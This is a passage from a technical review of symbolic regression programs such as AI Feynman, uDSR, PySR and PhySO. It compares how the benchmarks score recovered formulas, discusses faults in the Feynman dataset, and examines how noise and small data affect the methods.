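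Landajuela and colleagues tested uDSR on SRBench, which has 130 problems with known formulas. Of the 17 programs compared, uDSR recovered the most formulas exactly, AI Feynman came second, and the version with only the formula-writing network came fourth. uDSR also ranked first for prediction accuracy, while AI Feynman ranked sixth and the network alone ranked fourteenth. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (2025) gives uDSR's exact recovery rate on noiseless Feynman problems as about 70%.

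In an ablation study, Landajuela and colleagues ran uDSR with different combinations of its five parts and concluded that the parts complement one another. The rankings are consistent with this, since uDSR did better than both AI Feynman and the network alone. But they do not show how much of the gain came from splitting, because uDSR also added the other three methods.

*Deep Symbolic Optimization* (Hayes, Leno Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate ablation in which adding genetic programming to the formula-writing network raised the recovery rate from 45% to 74% on three sets of test formulas. Neither version used AI Feynman's tests, so much of uDSR's advantage over the network alone may not come from splitting.

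One of those test formulas suggests where splitting would help:

x⁴ − x³ + y²/2 − y

Hayes and colleagues trained the formula-writing network with three methods and compared it with ordinary genetic programming and Eureqa. None of them recovered the formula x⁴ − x³ + y²/2 − y in any of 100 runs. The sum test would split it into x⁴ − x³ and y²/2 − y, apart from constants, and each part is much shorter than the whole. AI Feynman would not need to split it, because its first polynomial fit covers every polynomial of degree 4.

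### Whether newer programs still need an accurate network

*KAN-SR* (2025) describes a program that keeps AI Feynman's original tests but uses KANs to find formulas for the smaller problems. Before training any KANs, it fits a small ordinary network to the data and uses that network to test for symmetry and separability, with the same error limit for separability as AI Feynman. An inaccurate network can therefore still lead the program to split a problem incorrectly.

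The network that Ibata and colleagues designed in 2026 should make the tests more reliable, but the tests still need a network. Derivatives can be estimated without one, but Deng and colleagues tested this and found that the estimates are very sensitive to noise.

When a program has only a table of data, the tests still require an estimate of the function at points not in the table, whether from a KAN, an ordinary network or simpler interpolation. Programs that start from known equations don't need this estimate, but they solve a different task.

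uDSR instead limits the damage from a mistake. It searches for a formula for the original table as well as for each of the smaller ones, so a false split does not prevent it from finding the correct formula. This protection works only if the whole formula is short enough to find without splitting, and the tests matter most for formulas that are too long.

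## Judging whether a law has been recovered

A program's recovery rate depends on what its testers accept as a correct formula. Udrescu and Tegmark accepted a formula only if its difference from the true one simplified to exactly zero. Later benchmarks use other tests, and the same formula can pass one test and fail another.

### Four tests

SRBench uses a looser version of the exact test. As *EditSR* (2026) quotes the rule, a formula solves the problem if it does not simplify to a constant and differs from the true formula by at most an added constant or a constant factor. A wrong constant elsewhere, such as inside an exponential, still counts as a failure.

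SRBench also reports how often a formula predicts the output accurately, using

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true output, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average output. A perfect formula has an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. SRBench counts a formula as accurate if R² is above 0.999.

Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, proposed a score that gives partial credit, the normalized edit distance. It is the smallest number of nodes one must insert, delete or rename to turn the candidate formula's tree into the true formula's tree, divided by the number of nodes in the true tree and capped at 1. Before the comparison, the algebra program SymPy simplifies both formulas, and a single symbol replaces all constants, so 2x and 3x have a distance of zero.

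The table applies the four tests to some examples. In the first example, m and v lie between 1 and 5. In the second, the speeds stay below a tenth of the speed of light.

| True formula | Formula found | Exact test | SRBench rule | R² | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mv²/2 | mv² | Fail | Pass | −1.5 | 0.17 |
| m₀/√(1 − v²/c²) | m₀ | Fail | Fail | 0.99996 | 0.91 |
| 0.399e^(−x²/2) | 0.399 × 0.607^(x²) | Pass, if SymPy recognizes it | Pass, if SymPy recognizes it | 1 | 0.25 |
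| μN | 0.999μN + 0.159x₂ | Fail | Fail | Above 0.999 if x₂ is small | 1 |

Under SRBench's rule, mv² counts as correct even though every energy it predicts is twice the true value. A formula that leaves out relativity passes the R² test because the speeds are too low for relativity to matter. The two formulas in the third row are the same function except for rounding, since 0.607 is e^(−1/2) to three decimal places, but their expression trees differ by two edits out of eight nodes.

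The last row is a real answer from AI Feynman. Matsubara and colleagues gave it data on friction, F = μN, with an irrelevant column x₂. The true tree has three nodes and the tree found has eight, so the edit takes five insertions. Dividing by the true tree's three nodes gives 5/3, which is capped at 1, the worst possible distance, even though the formula's first term is almost exactly the law. But if x₂ stays below about 0.02, the extra term is too small to bring R² under 0.999, and the formula counts as accurate.

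R² can also mislead on real data. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) ran 25 programs on tables that included Kepler's data for six planets. The closest any program came to Kepler's law was 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, where a is the rescaled size of the orbit. The R² rounds to 1.00, but the formula sets a maximum length for a planet's year, however far the planet is from the Sun. On noisy data, such as Edwin Hubble's measurements of galaxies, even the true law falls short of a perfect R², and a more complicated formula can score higher by fitting the noise.

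Testing outside the range of the data catches some of these mistakes. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of a cooling curve. The polynomial fitted those minutes well, but its predictions for later times fell below room temperature. Other mistakes are harder to see outside the range. The formulas x² and x² + log x differ by less than 0.001% at x = 1,000, though the logarithm may be the interesting part.

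### Recognizing equivalent formulas

No procedure can decide for every pair of formulas whether they are equivalent, so SymPy misses some correct answers. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (Martinek, 2025) gives an example in which one formula contains v₄² − v₅² and the other contains (v₄ − v₅)(v₄ + v₅). According to Matsubara and colleagues, SRBench's code also ignores coefficients smaller than 10⁻⁴. This cutoff makes sense for data between 1 and 5, but in standard units it could delete Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³.

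An alternative is to evaluate both formulas at 1,000 random points and check whether their difference or ratio stays constant. This numerical check can wrongly accept a formula, while the symbolic check can wrongly reject one, so the true recovery rate lies between the two results. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested both checks on rearranged Feynman formulas and found that both were always right, with the numerical check taking 0.03 seconds and the symbolic one 2.55. But they rearranged the formulas with SymPy, which may have made them unusually easy for SymPy to recognize.

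### Partial credit

Several methods now score a formula that is partly right. Suppose the true formula is (x + y)z and a program returns (x + y) + z. Matsubara and colleagues first use SymPy to merge the two additions into a single sum, x + y + z. Correcting this takes at least two edits, which they divide by the five nodes in the true formula's tree, so the distance is at least 2/5. Kahlmeyer and colleagues count one edit, from + to ×, and divide it by the two trees' combined ten nodes to get 1/10. They also use the Jaccard index, which is the number of sub-expressions the formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. Here it is 4/6, because the formulas share x, y, z and x + y, and the two full formulas bring the total to six.

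*EvoMO-SR* (2026) also compares the terms of a sum. By that measure, AI Feynman's friction formula would get half credit, for one correct term out of two, if 0.999 counts as 1. *L2G-SR* (2026) compares several rearrangements of each formula to reduce the penalty for writing the same formula differently. *SymbolicArena* (2026) gives a formula a score of 1 if it is equivalent to the correct one and at most 0.5 otherwise, depending on its expression tree, variables and operations.

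Partial credit does not always indicate progress towards a law. In the tests of Kahlmeyer and colleagues, ordinary linear regression had an average Jaccard index of 0.25, almost as high as the 0.28 of DSR, the formula-writing network that uDSR extends, but neither method recovered any formulas. Linear regression scored well because its formulas are short and contain few wrong sub-expressions.

### Faults in the Feynman database

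Matsubara and colleagues also criticized the data. The Feynman database draws even the speed of light at random, usually between 1 and 5. A program can therefore solve these problems by finding the right combination of columns, without having to find the constants of nature from measurements.

Data from a narrow range can also make rival laws look the same. Matsubara and colleagues point out that Einstein's rules for converting measurements between moving observers can look the same as Galileo's. Data on a hot body's radiation can similarly appear to follow a simpler law than the true one.

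About a quarter of the problems have between one and five duplicates. For example, friction, F = μN, and the force on a charge in an electric field, F = qE, are both products of two numbers between 1 and 5. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) renames the variables in the database, and both formulas become x₀x₁. Solving one guarantees a solution to the other.

Some of the values make no physical sense. In Bragg's law for the reflection of X-rays from a crystal, one variable must be a whole number, but the database draws it from all real numbers between 1 and 5. Some quantities that can be negative in reality are always positive in the database.

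Finally, the database does not test whether a program can ignore irrelevant variables, because every input column belongs in the formula. Someone studying friction might also record an object's speed and its area of contact with the ground, without knowing that neither affects the force in this law.

### The rebuilt datasets

Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt all 120 problems as a collection called SRSD ("symbolic regression for scientific discovery"). Constants have their real values and no longer appear as columns in the data. Most variables span a factor of 100 in a range typical of experiments, with each factor of ten equally likely. For gravitational waves, for example, the masses lie between 10²³ and 10²⁵ kg and the distances between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ m. Angles are sampled uniformly. The researchers also rewrote some formulas, such as the law of refraction, which no longer contains an arcsine.

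Each table has 10,000 rows, of which 8,000 are for training. There are 30 easy, 40 medium and 50 hard problems, graded by the number of operations in the formula and the width of the ranges. A second copy of each table has one to three dummy variables, whose values can be as small as 10⁻³³ or as large as 10³³.

Matsubara and colleagues tested eight programs, with up to 24 hours for each problem. The table gives the solution rates of three of them under SRBench's rule:

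| Problems | AI Feynman | uDSR | PySR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Medium | 2.5% | 17.5% | 30% |
| Hard | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Easy, with dummy variables | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Medium, with dummy variables | 0% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Hard, with dummy variables | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without dummy variables, AI Feynman solved 11 of the 120 problems (9%), compared with 53% on the original database in SRBench. Different teams ran the two tests, so different settings may explain part of the drop. But DSR fell only from 19% to 16%, so the new data did not make the problems harder for every method by the same amount.

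The results also show that R² and the solution rate can differ widely. On the easy set, uDSR had an R² above 0.999 on all 30 problems but recovered only half of the formulas. When Matsubara and colleagues added dummy variables to this set, DSR's share of accurate formulas rose from 63% to 77%, while its solution rate fell from 47% to 10%. Across all the problems with dummy variables, about 45% of DSR's accurate formulas contained at least one dummy variable, compared with none of PySR's.

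Irrelevant columns still cause difficulty for newer programs. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) reports the highest solution rates in its comparison, with or without these dummy variables, but adding them lowers recovery on some sets.

### Why these data are hard for AI Feynman

Matsubara and colleagues do not analyse why AI Feynman did so badly, but its design suggests several reasons, including the wide range of the outputs. The electric field of a charge is proportional to q/r². In the rebuilt data, q and r both range from 0.1 to 10, so q/r² ranges from 0.001 to 1,000. Its root-mean-square is about 77, mostly because of a few very large values. A surrogate network with a relative validation error of 10⁻³ would be off by about 0.077, which is larger than the output in 22% of the rows.

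With q and r between 1 and 5, as in the original database, the same validation error would never exceed about 2.3% of the output. AI Feynman can find a formula as simple as q/r² without a network, but longer formulas with similar ranges depend on tests that use the network. The product test is especially vulnerable. At the average q and r in the rebuilt table, an error of 0.077 is about 17% of the value it divides by. A wide range of outputs had already made this test miss the split in the gravitational-wave formula.

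Very small outputs can make a wrong formula look correct. One of the easy formulas gives the energy of a magnetic dipole, which is at most 10⁻²⁴ joules in the rebuilt data. The second version of AI Feynman measures errors with a precision of about 10⁻⁹, so it would treat U = 0 as practically perfect unless someone rescaled the output first.

The missing columns for constants matter too. Dimensional analysis can't form the ratio v/c if the table doesn't contain c, so the program has to find a number such as 1/c² ≈ 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁷ inside the formula. Matsubara and colleagues also list no table of units among their settings for AI Feynman.

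Dummy variables add inputs that the network must learn to ignore, and their scale can make the symmetry tests unreliable. For example, adding 1 to a column whose values are around 10⁻²⁰ moves every point far outside the range of the data. The extra term in the friction formula could also come from wrongly splitting the function into a sum.

Surrogate networks may still work despite these problems. *KAN-SR*, which keeps AI Feynman's original tests but uses different networks to find the formulas, reports solution rates of 93.3%, 60% and 12% on the easy, medium and hard sets. Adding dummy variables lowers these rates only slightly, to 86.7%, 55% and 10%. The comparison with other methods is not fully controlled, because the researchers ran only their own program and took the other results from Matsubara and colleagues.

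The rebuilt tables still leave out measurement noise. Matsubara and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour methods that work only on clean data. In a separate test, they added noise to the easy set at 0.1% of the output's typical size, and AI Feynman's average edit distance rose from 0.65 to 0.80. (SRBench also tested noise, on the original ranges.)

### Comparing the scores with human judgement

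To find out which score agrees better with scientists' judgments, Matsubara and colleagues asked 23 volunteers, all of whom had a doctorate or were studying for one, to compare formulas from these experiments with the true ones. The volunteers rated formulas for 24 problems on a scale from 1 (completely different) to 5 (equivalent).

The correlation between the ratings and the edit distance was −0.416. It is negative because a smaller distance means a better match. The correlation between the ratings and R² was 0.005, practically zero.

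The volunteers' ratings only moderately support edit distance as a measure of how similar formulas look, since the correlation of −0.416 accounts for about 17% of the variation in the ratings. R² may also have been at a disadvantage because Matsubara and colleagues used only problems where the formula with the best R² was not the one with the best edit distance. The volunteers also judged similarity to the true formula, which R² does not measure. The study did not include the solution rate.

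### Correct formulas that get bad scores

Martinek tried to fix the scoring of the rebuilt problems by listing acceptable forms for each formula. A new form can be added to the list if it is equivalent to the reference and at most 20% longer. PySR's solution rate rose from 26.7% to 44.7%, and another program, TiSR, reached 69.4%.

Scoring only partly explains PySR's improvement. Martinek also changed the available operations and limited each formula to 1.5 times the length of the true one, which is impossible when the law is unknown. The new test also counts a success if the correct formula appears anywhere on the program's list of best candidates, whereas Matsubara and colleagues selected one formula by its error on the validation rows. The difference may be small with noiseless data, but a scientist with noisy data would still have to choose from the list.

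A formula of the correct form can also score badly during the search. Many programs propose a form such as sin(bx) and then adjust b to fit the data. Suppose the data follow sin(10x) for x from 0 to 10. With b = 9, the mean squared error is about 1.06, while the formula y = 0 has an error of only 0.50. The error falls sharply only when b is within about 0.3 of 10. A method that starts at b = 1 and adjusts b to reduce the error will probably stop at a shallow local minimum far from 10, and the program will discard the correct form.

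Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, measured how often this happens. They took formulas that the program LLM-SR had discarded and refitted their constants more carefully. On average, 22% of them then did better than the formula the program had preferred at the time, and in the worst run 66% did. The search had lost better candidates because of poor fitting, though these were not necessarily the true formulas.

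Their own method, SAGE-Fit, first uses linear equations to find the constants it can, such as a in a·sin(bx + c). It then tries several starting values for the remaining constants, chosen to give very different outputs. In a test on 200 promising formulas, the usual method with one starting point fitted 70% of them much worse than the best method did. Using several random starting points reduced this share to 54.5%, and SAGE-Fit reduced it to 9.5%, though SAGE-Fit took 0.57 seconds per formula instead of 0.16.

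Wang and colleagues then put SAGE-Fit into PySR. With the same time limit, the share of formulas it recovered rose from 2.8% to 8.3% on chemistry problems and from 13% to 29% on biology problems. They had also applied SAGE-Fit to the unmodified program's final formulas, so the gain came from a better search, not just from better constants at the end. A low recovery rate can therefore mean that a program never proposed the right form, or that it did and then fitted the constants badly.

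### A checklist for recovery rates

- **Data:** Check whether the problems come from the original Feynman database or the rebuilt one. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* reports 74% on the original noiseless data, which is not comparable with PySR's 26.7% on the rebuilt data.
- **Definition of success:** A high R² alone does not show that a program found the law. For a solution rate, check whether a wrong constant factor is acceptable.
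- **Choice of formula:** Check whether the program had to choose one formula or only include the right one in a list.
- **Advance information:** Units, a suitable set of operations or a limit on length can make a problem much easier. Units added about 10 percentage points to the 74% above.
- **Difficulty:** Look for noise, dummy variables and realistic ranges, and for the number of distinct problems. One problem in the medium set is worth 2.5 percentage points.
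- **Rival programs:** Results for the same program can vary between studies. *GESR* (2026) gives PySR an average edit distance of 0.448 on the easy set, while Matsubara and colleagues give 0.269.
- **Unseen formulas:** Developers can tune a program to public problems, and language models may have memorized textbook formulas. On the 1,000 secret formulas of Kahlmeyer and colleagues, PySR recovered 29%, and none of the other four symbolic regression programs recovered more than 5%.

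## How other systems compare when data are noisy or few

AI Feynman's developers tested the program on noisy data from the Feynman equations, but compared it only with its earlier version. La Cava and colleagues compared AI Feynman with 13 other programs at several noise levels in their open benchmark, SRBench.

### The 2021 experiment

La Cava and colleagues used 130 problems with known formulas, 116 from the Feynman database and 14 from a textbook by Steven Strogatz. The Strogatz problems describe seven systems in which two quantities change together, such as predators and prey. In one of these problems, two bar magnets have angles θ and φ, and the program has to find dθ/dt = 0.5 sin(θ − φ) − sin θ from a table of θ, φ and dθ/dt.

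Each program ran ten times on every problem at every noise level. A run could use up to 10,000 rows and ended after a million candidate formulas or eight hours on one processor core. The noise had a standard deviation of 0, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 times the root-mean-square size of the output. Solution rates follow SRBench's rule, under which a formula counts as correct even if it is off by a constant factor or an added constant.

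La Cava and colleagues show the results under noise only in a chart, but Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan (2026), in *Vitrify Exact Learning*, list the published rates. Here are the solution rates of six programs on the Feynman problems, in per cent:

| Program | No noise | 0.1% noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman | 55.8 | 33.1 | 13.0 | 0.7 |
| AFP_FE, which uses Eureqa's published methods | 27.0 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 13.5 |
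| GP-GOMEA | 26.8 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| DSR | 19.7 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 16.8 |
| Operon | 16.6 | 13.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| gplearn | 16.3 | 17.0 | 16.9 | 16.6 |

AI Feynman solved by far the most problems on clean data and still led at 0.1% noise. At 1% noise four programs did better, and at 10% seven did. Without noise, the open-source version of Eureqa's methods solved half as many problems as AI Feynman, but with 10% noise it solved about 19 times as many.

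On the Strogatz problems, AI Feynman's rate fell from 27.1% without noise to 2.1% with 10% noise. GP-GOMEA had the highest rate on clean data, 29.5%, but La Cava and colleagues found few significant differences among the top ten programs. The 53% they report for AI Feynman on clean data is the average over all 130 problems.

### Why the developers got better results

Udrescu and colleagues reported that the second version of AI Feynman solved 73 of the 100 Feynman equations with noise of 10⁻¹. La Cava and colleagues tested the same version, as SRBench's website confirms, and it solved almost none. Several differences between the experiments may have contributed:

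- **Units.** La Cava and colleagues used the original tables, before any simplification by dimensional analysis, and the settings they list for AI Feynman include no table of units. The program therefore had to search for longer formulas with more variables.
- **Rows.** The limit of 10,000 rows is a tenth of what Udrescu and Tegmark describe. If a network's error from noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, it would be about three times larger here.
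- **Settings.** Udrescu and Tegmark tuned the first version on the Feynman equations. La Cava and colleagues chose each program's settings on a separate set of 122 problems, most of which had little of the structure that AI Feynman looks for.
- **Scoring.** SRBench rounds constants to three decimals and relies on SymPy to recognize equivalent formulas. When Irwin and colleagues used this test on their own program, it rejected formulas for 20 Feynman problems that matched the data to one part in a billion. Most of these contained square roots.

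La Cava and colleagues did not test these causes separately. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because AI Feynman's formulas also predicted badly. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) reports that with 10% noise their average R² was negative on both sets of problems, which is worse than always predicting the average output. (A few very bad formulas can pull this average down.)

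La Cava and colleagues also found that each table in the Feynman database has a million rows, not 100,000, which explains how Udrescu and Tegmark could use a million for Newton's law of gravitation.

### Why noise affects the structure tests so much

When a program fits a complete formula, every row helps to determine its few constants, so most of the noise averages out. For a least-squares fit with p adjustable constants, N rows and noise of size σ, the typical error of the fitted function is about

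σ √(p/N)

With 10% noise and 10,000 rows, a correct formula with two constants would be off by about 0.14%. A surrogate network has tens of thousands of weights, and even if it behaved as if it had only 1,000, it would be off by about 3.2%. AI Feynman's tests then compare several of the network's outputs or take its derivatives, which can increase the error.

Averaging also helps a program choose between complete formulas. Suppose a wrong formula typically differs from the true one by 1% of the output. Its mean squared error is then higher by 0.01² = 0.0001. With 10% noise and 10,000 rows, the random variation in this increase is about 2 × 0.1 × 0.01/√10,000 = 0.00002, so the wrong formula is clearly worse, even though the noise in each row is ten times the difference between the formulas.

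But Operon and GP-GOMEA also fit complete formulas, and both recovered hardly any formulas at 10% noise. Fitting a complete formula averages out the noise only if the formula has few constants. In a long formula, the spare constants can fit the noise. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* reports that Operon's formulas for the Feynman problems grew from 70 to 89 nodes as the noise increased.

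DSR returns some of the shortest formulas in SRBench, and gplearn does not optimize its constants, so both have less opportunity to fit noise. This probably explains why their solution rates hardly change as noise increases. However, both solve fewer than a fifth of the problems even on clean data, so their rates may be steady partly because they solve only the easy ones.

Irwin and colleagues' method is even more sensitive to noise than AI Feynman. It looks for exact relations in the data, such as a differential equation whose coefficients are simple fractions. It solved 74.1% of the Feynman problems without noise, the highest rate in their comparison, but only 0.9% with 0.1% noise. In 325 of its 390 noisy runs it returned no formula, which is safer than returning a wrong one.

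### Genetic programs that fit constants

Older genetic programs had to find constants by changing them at random. Operon instead adjusts the constants in its candidate formulas by nonlinear least squares. It approximates each formula as a linear function of its constants, solves for better values, and repeats.

This makes Operon very good at prediction. On clean Feynman data, its formulas had an R² above 0.999 in 85.2% of runs, although only 16.6% were exactly right. But noise can reduce this accuracy. On the Strogatz problems, the share of accurate formulas fell from 86.4% without noise to 5.0% with 10% noise.

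GP-GOMEA is designed to keep useful parts of a formula together. In each generation, it builds a statistical model of which positions in the formula trees depend on one another, then exchanges those positions as a block. This partly addresses Udrescu and Tegmark's objection that genetic programming can lose the parts of a correct formula before combining them. With 10% noise, 32.1% of its formulas for the Strogatz problems were accurate, compared with 5.0% of Operon's.

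PySR evolves a population of formulas and fits their constants with gradient-based methods. It was not part of the 2021 experiment, but Kahlmeyer and colleagues later tested it on 40 Feynman equations in ERBench. It recovered 96.5% of them with five data points per input dimension and all of them with 80. UDFS, a systematic search, recovered all 40 at every sample size. UDFS works best on short formulas, so these equations were probably easy.

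Irwin and colleagues gave PySR a harder test on all 120 Feynman equations, with 1,000 clean rows and one minute for each. It recovered 64, compared with 54 for Operon and 69 for Flash-ANSR, a pretrained network. They also ran PySR on 389 clean tables with one input. It returned a formula for every table, and 239 were correct. Another 42 were accurate within the range of the data but wrong beyond it.

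### Systematic search with helper variables

*Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, 2024) describes UDFS. Like AI Feynman's brute-force search, UDFS tries many short formulas without favouring those that resemble earlier successes. It stores each formula as a graph in which a repeated part appears only once. For example, x⁴ + x³ equals x²(x² + x), which takes only three operations if x² is computed once.

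For longer formulas, UDFS adds a column to the table, whereas AI Feynman tries to remove one. Take

f = (x₁x₂² + x₁)/x₂

Adding z = x₁/x₂ as an extra input turns the formula x₁x₂ + x₁/x₂ into the polynomial x₁x₂ + z. To find a helpful z, the program tries many short expressions and checks how well a polynomial in the original inputs and z fits the output. This check uses every row of data and needs no neural network.

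On the SRBench problems, UDFS with helper variables recovered more formulas on average than any of the 2021 programs, and more from noisy data. The same comparison also gave partial credit for shared sub-expressions, and by that measure DSR ranked above AI Feynman because noise affected it less. The number of possible graphs grows very quickly with the number of operations, so UDFS samples up to 200,000 graph shapes and can miss a formula whose shape is not in the sample.

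### Networks that write formulas

Deep symbolic regression (DSR) is the formula-writing network that uDSR extends. It concentrates its training on the best formulas in each batch, because a scientist needs only one good formula and ordinary reinforcement learning would improve the average one. DSR doesn't need to estimate the target function between data points. At 10% noise, it had the highest solution rate in the 2021 experiment, 16.8%.

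PhySO uses the same kind of training but allows only formulas with consistent units. Suppose the target is an energy and the formula so far is "m ×", where m is a mass. The rest must have the units of a squared speed, so if v is a speed, v × v is allowed but v alone is not. PhySO also rules out v + t, because a speed and a time can't be added, and the sine of v, because a sine needs an input without units.

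AI Feynman uses units once, to reduce the number of variables before the search. PhySO uses them at every step, so a term that fits the noise can't enter the formula unless its units match. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) reports that PhySO recovered 58.5% of the Feynman formulas from clean data. *Physical Symbolic Optimization* (2023) compares PhySO with 17 other methods and ranks it second without noise and first once the noise exceeds 0.1%.

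In these comparisons, PhySO had information that AI Feynman did not. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* concludes that PhySO surpasses AI Feynman's second version on clean data, but PhySO's rate is within three percentage points of AI Feynman's rate in SRBench, where AI Feynman apparently ran without units. The benefit over DSR is also uncertain, because the same paper gives DSR a score of about 42%, while SRBench's published rate for DSR is 19.7%. PhySO also requires the user to know the units of every variable and constant.

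Units can help other kinds of search too. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* reports that QDSR, a genetic program that uses dimensional analysis and some extra variables, recovered nearly 92% of 117 Feynman formulas without noise and 79.4% with noise of 0.1. The 79.4% rate is far above any in the 2021 experiment, though the extra variables helped with some of the most difficult formulas.

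Other networks learn from large collections of artificial problems before they see the user's data. *EditSR* describes one that proposes a formula and then edits it to correct errors. Its solution rate on the Feynman problems stayed above 50% at all three noise levels tested, while the rates of AI Feynman, Operon, GP-GOMEA and uDSR fell more sharply.

Another pretrained network, RASR, had an R² above the accuracy threshold on 65.0% of the Strogatz problems with 10% noise, compared with 41.4% for Flash-ANSR. RASR did much worse on problems with many variables. On clean Feynman data, it was accurate on 86.7% of the problems with at most five variables, but on only 22.1% of those with six or more, compared with 70.0% for Flash-ANSR and 47.1% for Operon.

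### Bayesian methods

With few or noisy data, several formulas may be plausible, and returning only one hides the uncertainty. Bayesian methods give each formula a probability:

P(formula | data) ∝ P(data | formula) × P(formula)

The last factor, the prior, is the formula's probability before anyone looks at the data. Most methods use a prior that favours short or familiar formulas.

The Bayesian machine scientist takes its prior from 4,080 formulas in Wikipedia articles, according to Kahlmeyer and colleagues. It matches how often each operation appears in them. For a formula with k fitted constants and N rows, it calculates a description length, approximately

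H = (N/2) ln(2πs²) + N/2 + ((k + 1)/2) ln N − ln P(formula)

Here s is the typical size of the remaining errors. The program estimates s from the data, so the user doesn't have to know the noise level. A formula with a smaller H is more probable. The errors count in proportion to the number of rows. The first version of AI Feynman used the square root of that number, so it needed much more data to reject a simple approximation.

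The program explores formulas by making small changes. From θ₀x₁, it might move to θ₀ + x₁, θ₀x₁ + x₂ or θ₀e^(x₂). It always accepts a change that lowers H and sometimes accepts one that raises it. For example, it accepts a change that raises H by 2 with probability e⁻², or about one in seven. The search can therefore leave a formula that fits well but has the wrong form.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested its predictions with tables of 25 to 400 rows. The best formula predicted new data about as well as the noise allowed, except in small tables with intermediate noise. A neural network did equally well when noise was high, but when noise was low its errors stopped shrinking because it could not interpolate accurately enough between the rows. AI Feynman's surrogate network has the same limitation.

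A Bayesian approach does not guarantee good results. Bayesian Symbolic Regression, an earlier program and one of the 14 in SRBench, solved only 2.5% of the Feynman problems when the data had no noise.

#### Sampling with a population of formulas

Bomarito and Leser (2025), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling*, start with 2,000 random formulas and gradually increase the influence of the data. Each formula has a score q, which measures how well it explains the data and includes a penalty for constants. A changed formula with score q′ replaces its parent with probability

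(q′/q)^φ

or always, if its score is higher. The exponent φ rises from 0 to 1 during the run. If the new score is a hundredth of the old one, the replacement happens 63% of the time at φ = 0.1 but only 1% of the time at φ = 1. The program therefore explores widely at first and becomes selective later.

Bomarito and Leser tested the method on 12 difficult Feynman problems, using 500 rows of data with 10% noise and 20 repeats. It overfitted 5 of the 12, while genetic programs overfitted almost all of them. The genetic programs were versions of the same software with a different selection rule or score, so the comparison is well controlled, but it doesn't show how the method would do against Operon or PySR.

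In the test, choosing the formula that appeared most often in the final population usually gave a better result than choosing the one with the best score on the training data. It also gave a better result than choosing with a separate validation set, even though that method used extra data.

#### Training a network to sample formulas

In *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning*, Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues (2026) train a network to write each formula with the probability Bayes' rule gives it. Their program, ERRLESS, writes formulas in reverse Polish notation, as AI Feynman does, and checks the units as it writes.

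The scores here measure prediction rather than recovery. Each is the share of problems on which a program's typical R² reaches a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. On noisy Feynman data, ERRLESS scored 0.924, PhySO 0.893 and DSR 0.873. ERRLESS's score barely changed between 0.1% and 10% noise. Operon and GP-GOMEA scored higher, but their formulas were longer.

For the charge density of a moving object, ρ₀/√(1 − v²/c²), ERRLESS's best candidate was ρ₀/cos(v/c), the same low-speed approximation that appeared among AI Feynman's candidates for kinetic energy. Boussif and colleagues attribute the mistake to the prior, which favours short formulas, and expect more data to correct it.

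Bomarito and Leser's program found a better single formula than ERRLESS in six of seven tests, each on a short formula with only 20 noisy rows of data. ERRLESS made better predictions when each program averaged over many sampled formulas, because some of the other program's samples gave enormous values outside the training data. But ERRLESS's average had a positive R² in only two tests, so 20 noisy rows were usually too few for either program to make reliable predictions by averaging.

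### When no method can find the formula

Better programs can't solve every noisy problem. The noise limit that Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues calculated comes from comparing the description lengths of the true formula and a constant. The true formula predicts better, which saves

(N/2) ln(1 + δ²/s²)

Here N is the number of rows, s is the noise and δ is the standard deviation of the true formula's output. The true formula is also longer and may have more constants, which costs

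Δ + ((k − 1)/2) ln N

where Δ is the difference in length apart from the constants. As the noise grows, the saving shrinks towards zero but the cost stays the same. Above the level at which they are equal, the constant is the more probable explanation, even though it is wrong. Solving for s gives

s = δ / √(e^((2Δ + (k − 1) ln N)/N) − 1)

When the data have many rows, this reduces to the simpler approximation given earlier for AI Feynman's false formulas, but the exact expression matters when there are few. The table gives the limit for k = 1 and Δ = 10. The last column applies the same calculation to a rival formula that is simpler by the same amount. It shows how far the rival must typically differ from the true formula before data with 10% noise favour the true one.

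| Rows | Noise limit against a constant | Difference needed at 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40δ | 25% |
| 25 | 0.90δ | 11% |
| 100 | 2.1δ | 4.7% |
| 400 | 4.4δ | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 22δ | 0.45% |

Ten rows can therefore be enough to reject a constant, but not a simpler formula that is within 20% of the truth.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested the predicted noise limit on two formulas, generating 40 data tables for each combination of table size and noise level. When they divided the noise by the predicted limit, the share of tables that favoured the true formula followed nearly the same curve for all table sizes. Near the limit, many formulas were about equally probable, and predictions were worst.

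By this calculation, the limit does not explain AI Feynman's collapse in SRBench. With 10,000 rows and 10% noise, only rival formulas within about half a per cent of the true one should be able to beat it. Most of the failures were therefore probably due to the programs rather than the data, and QDSR's 79.4% supports this. Similarly, if ρ₀/cos(v/c) typically differed from the true formula by 1%, about 2,000 rows would be enough to reject it at 10% noise, so ERRLESS may not have found the true formula.

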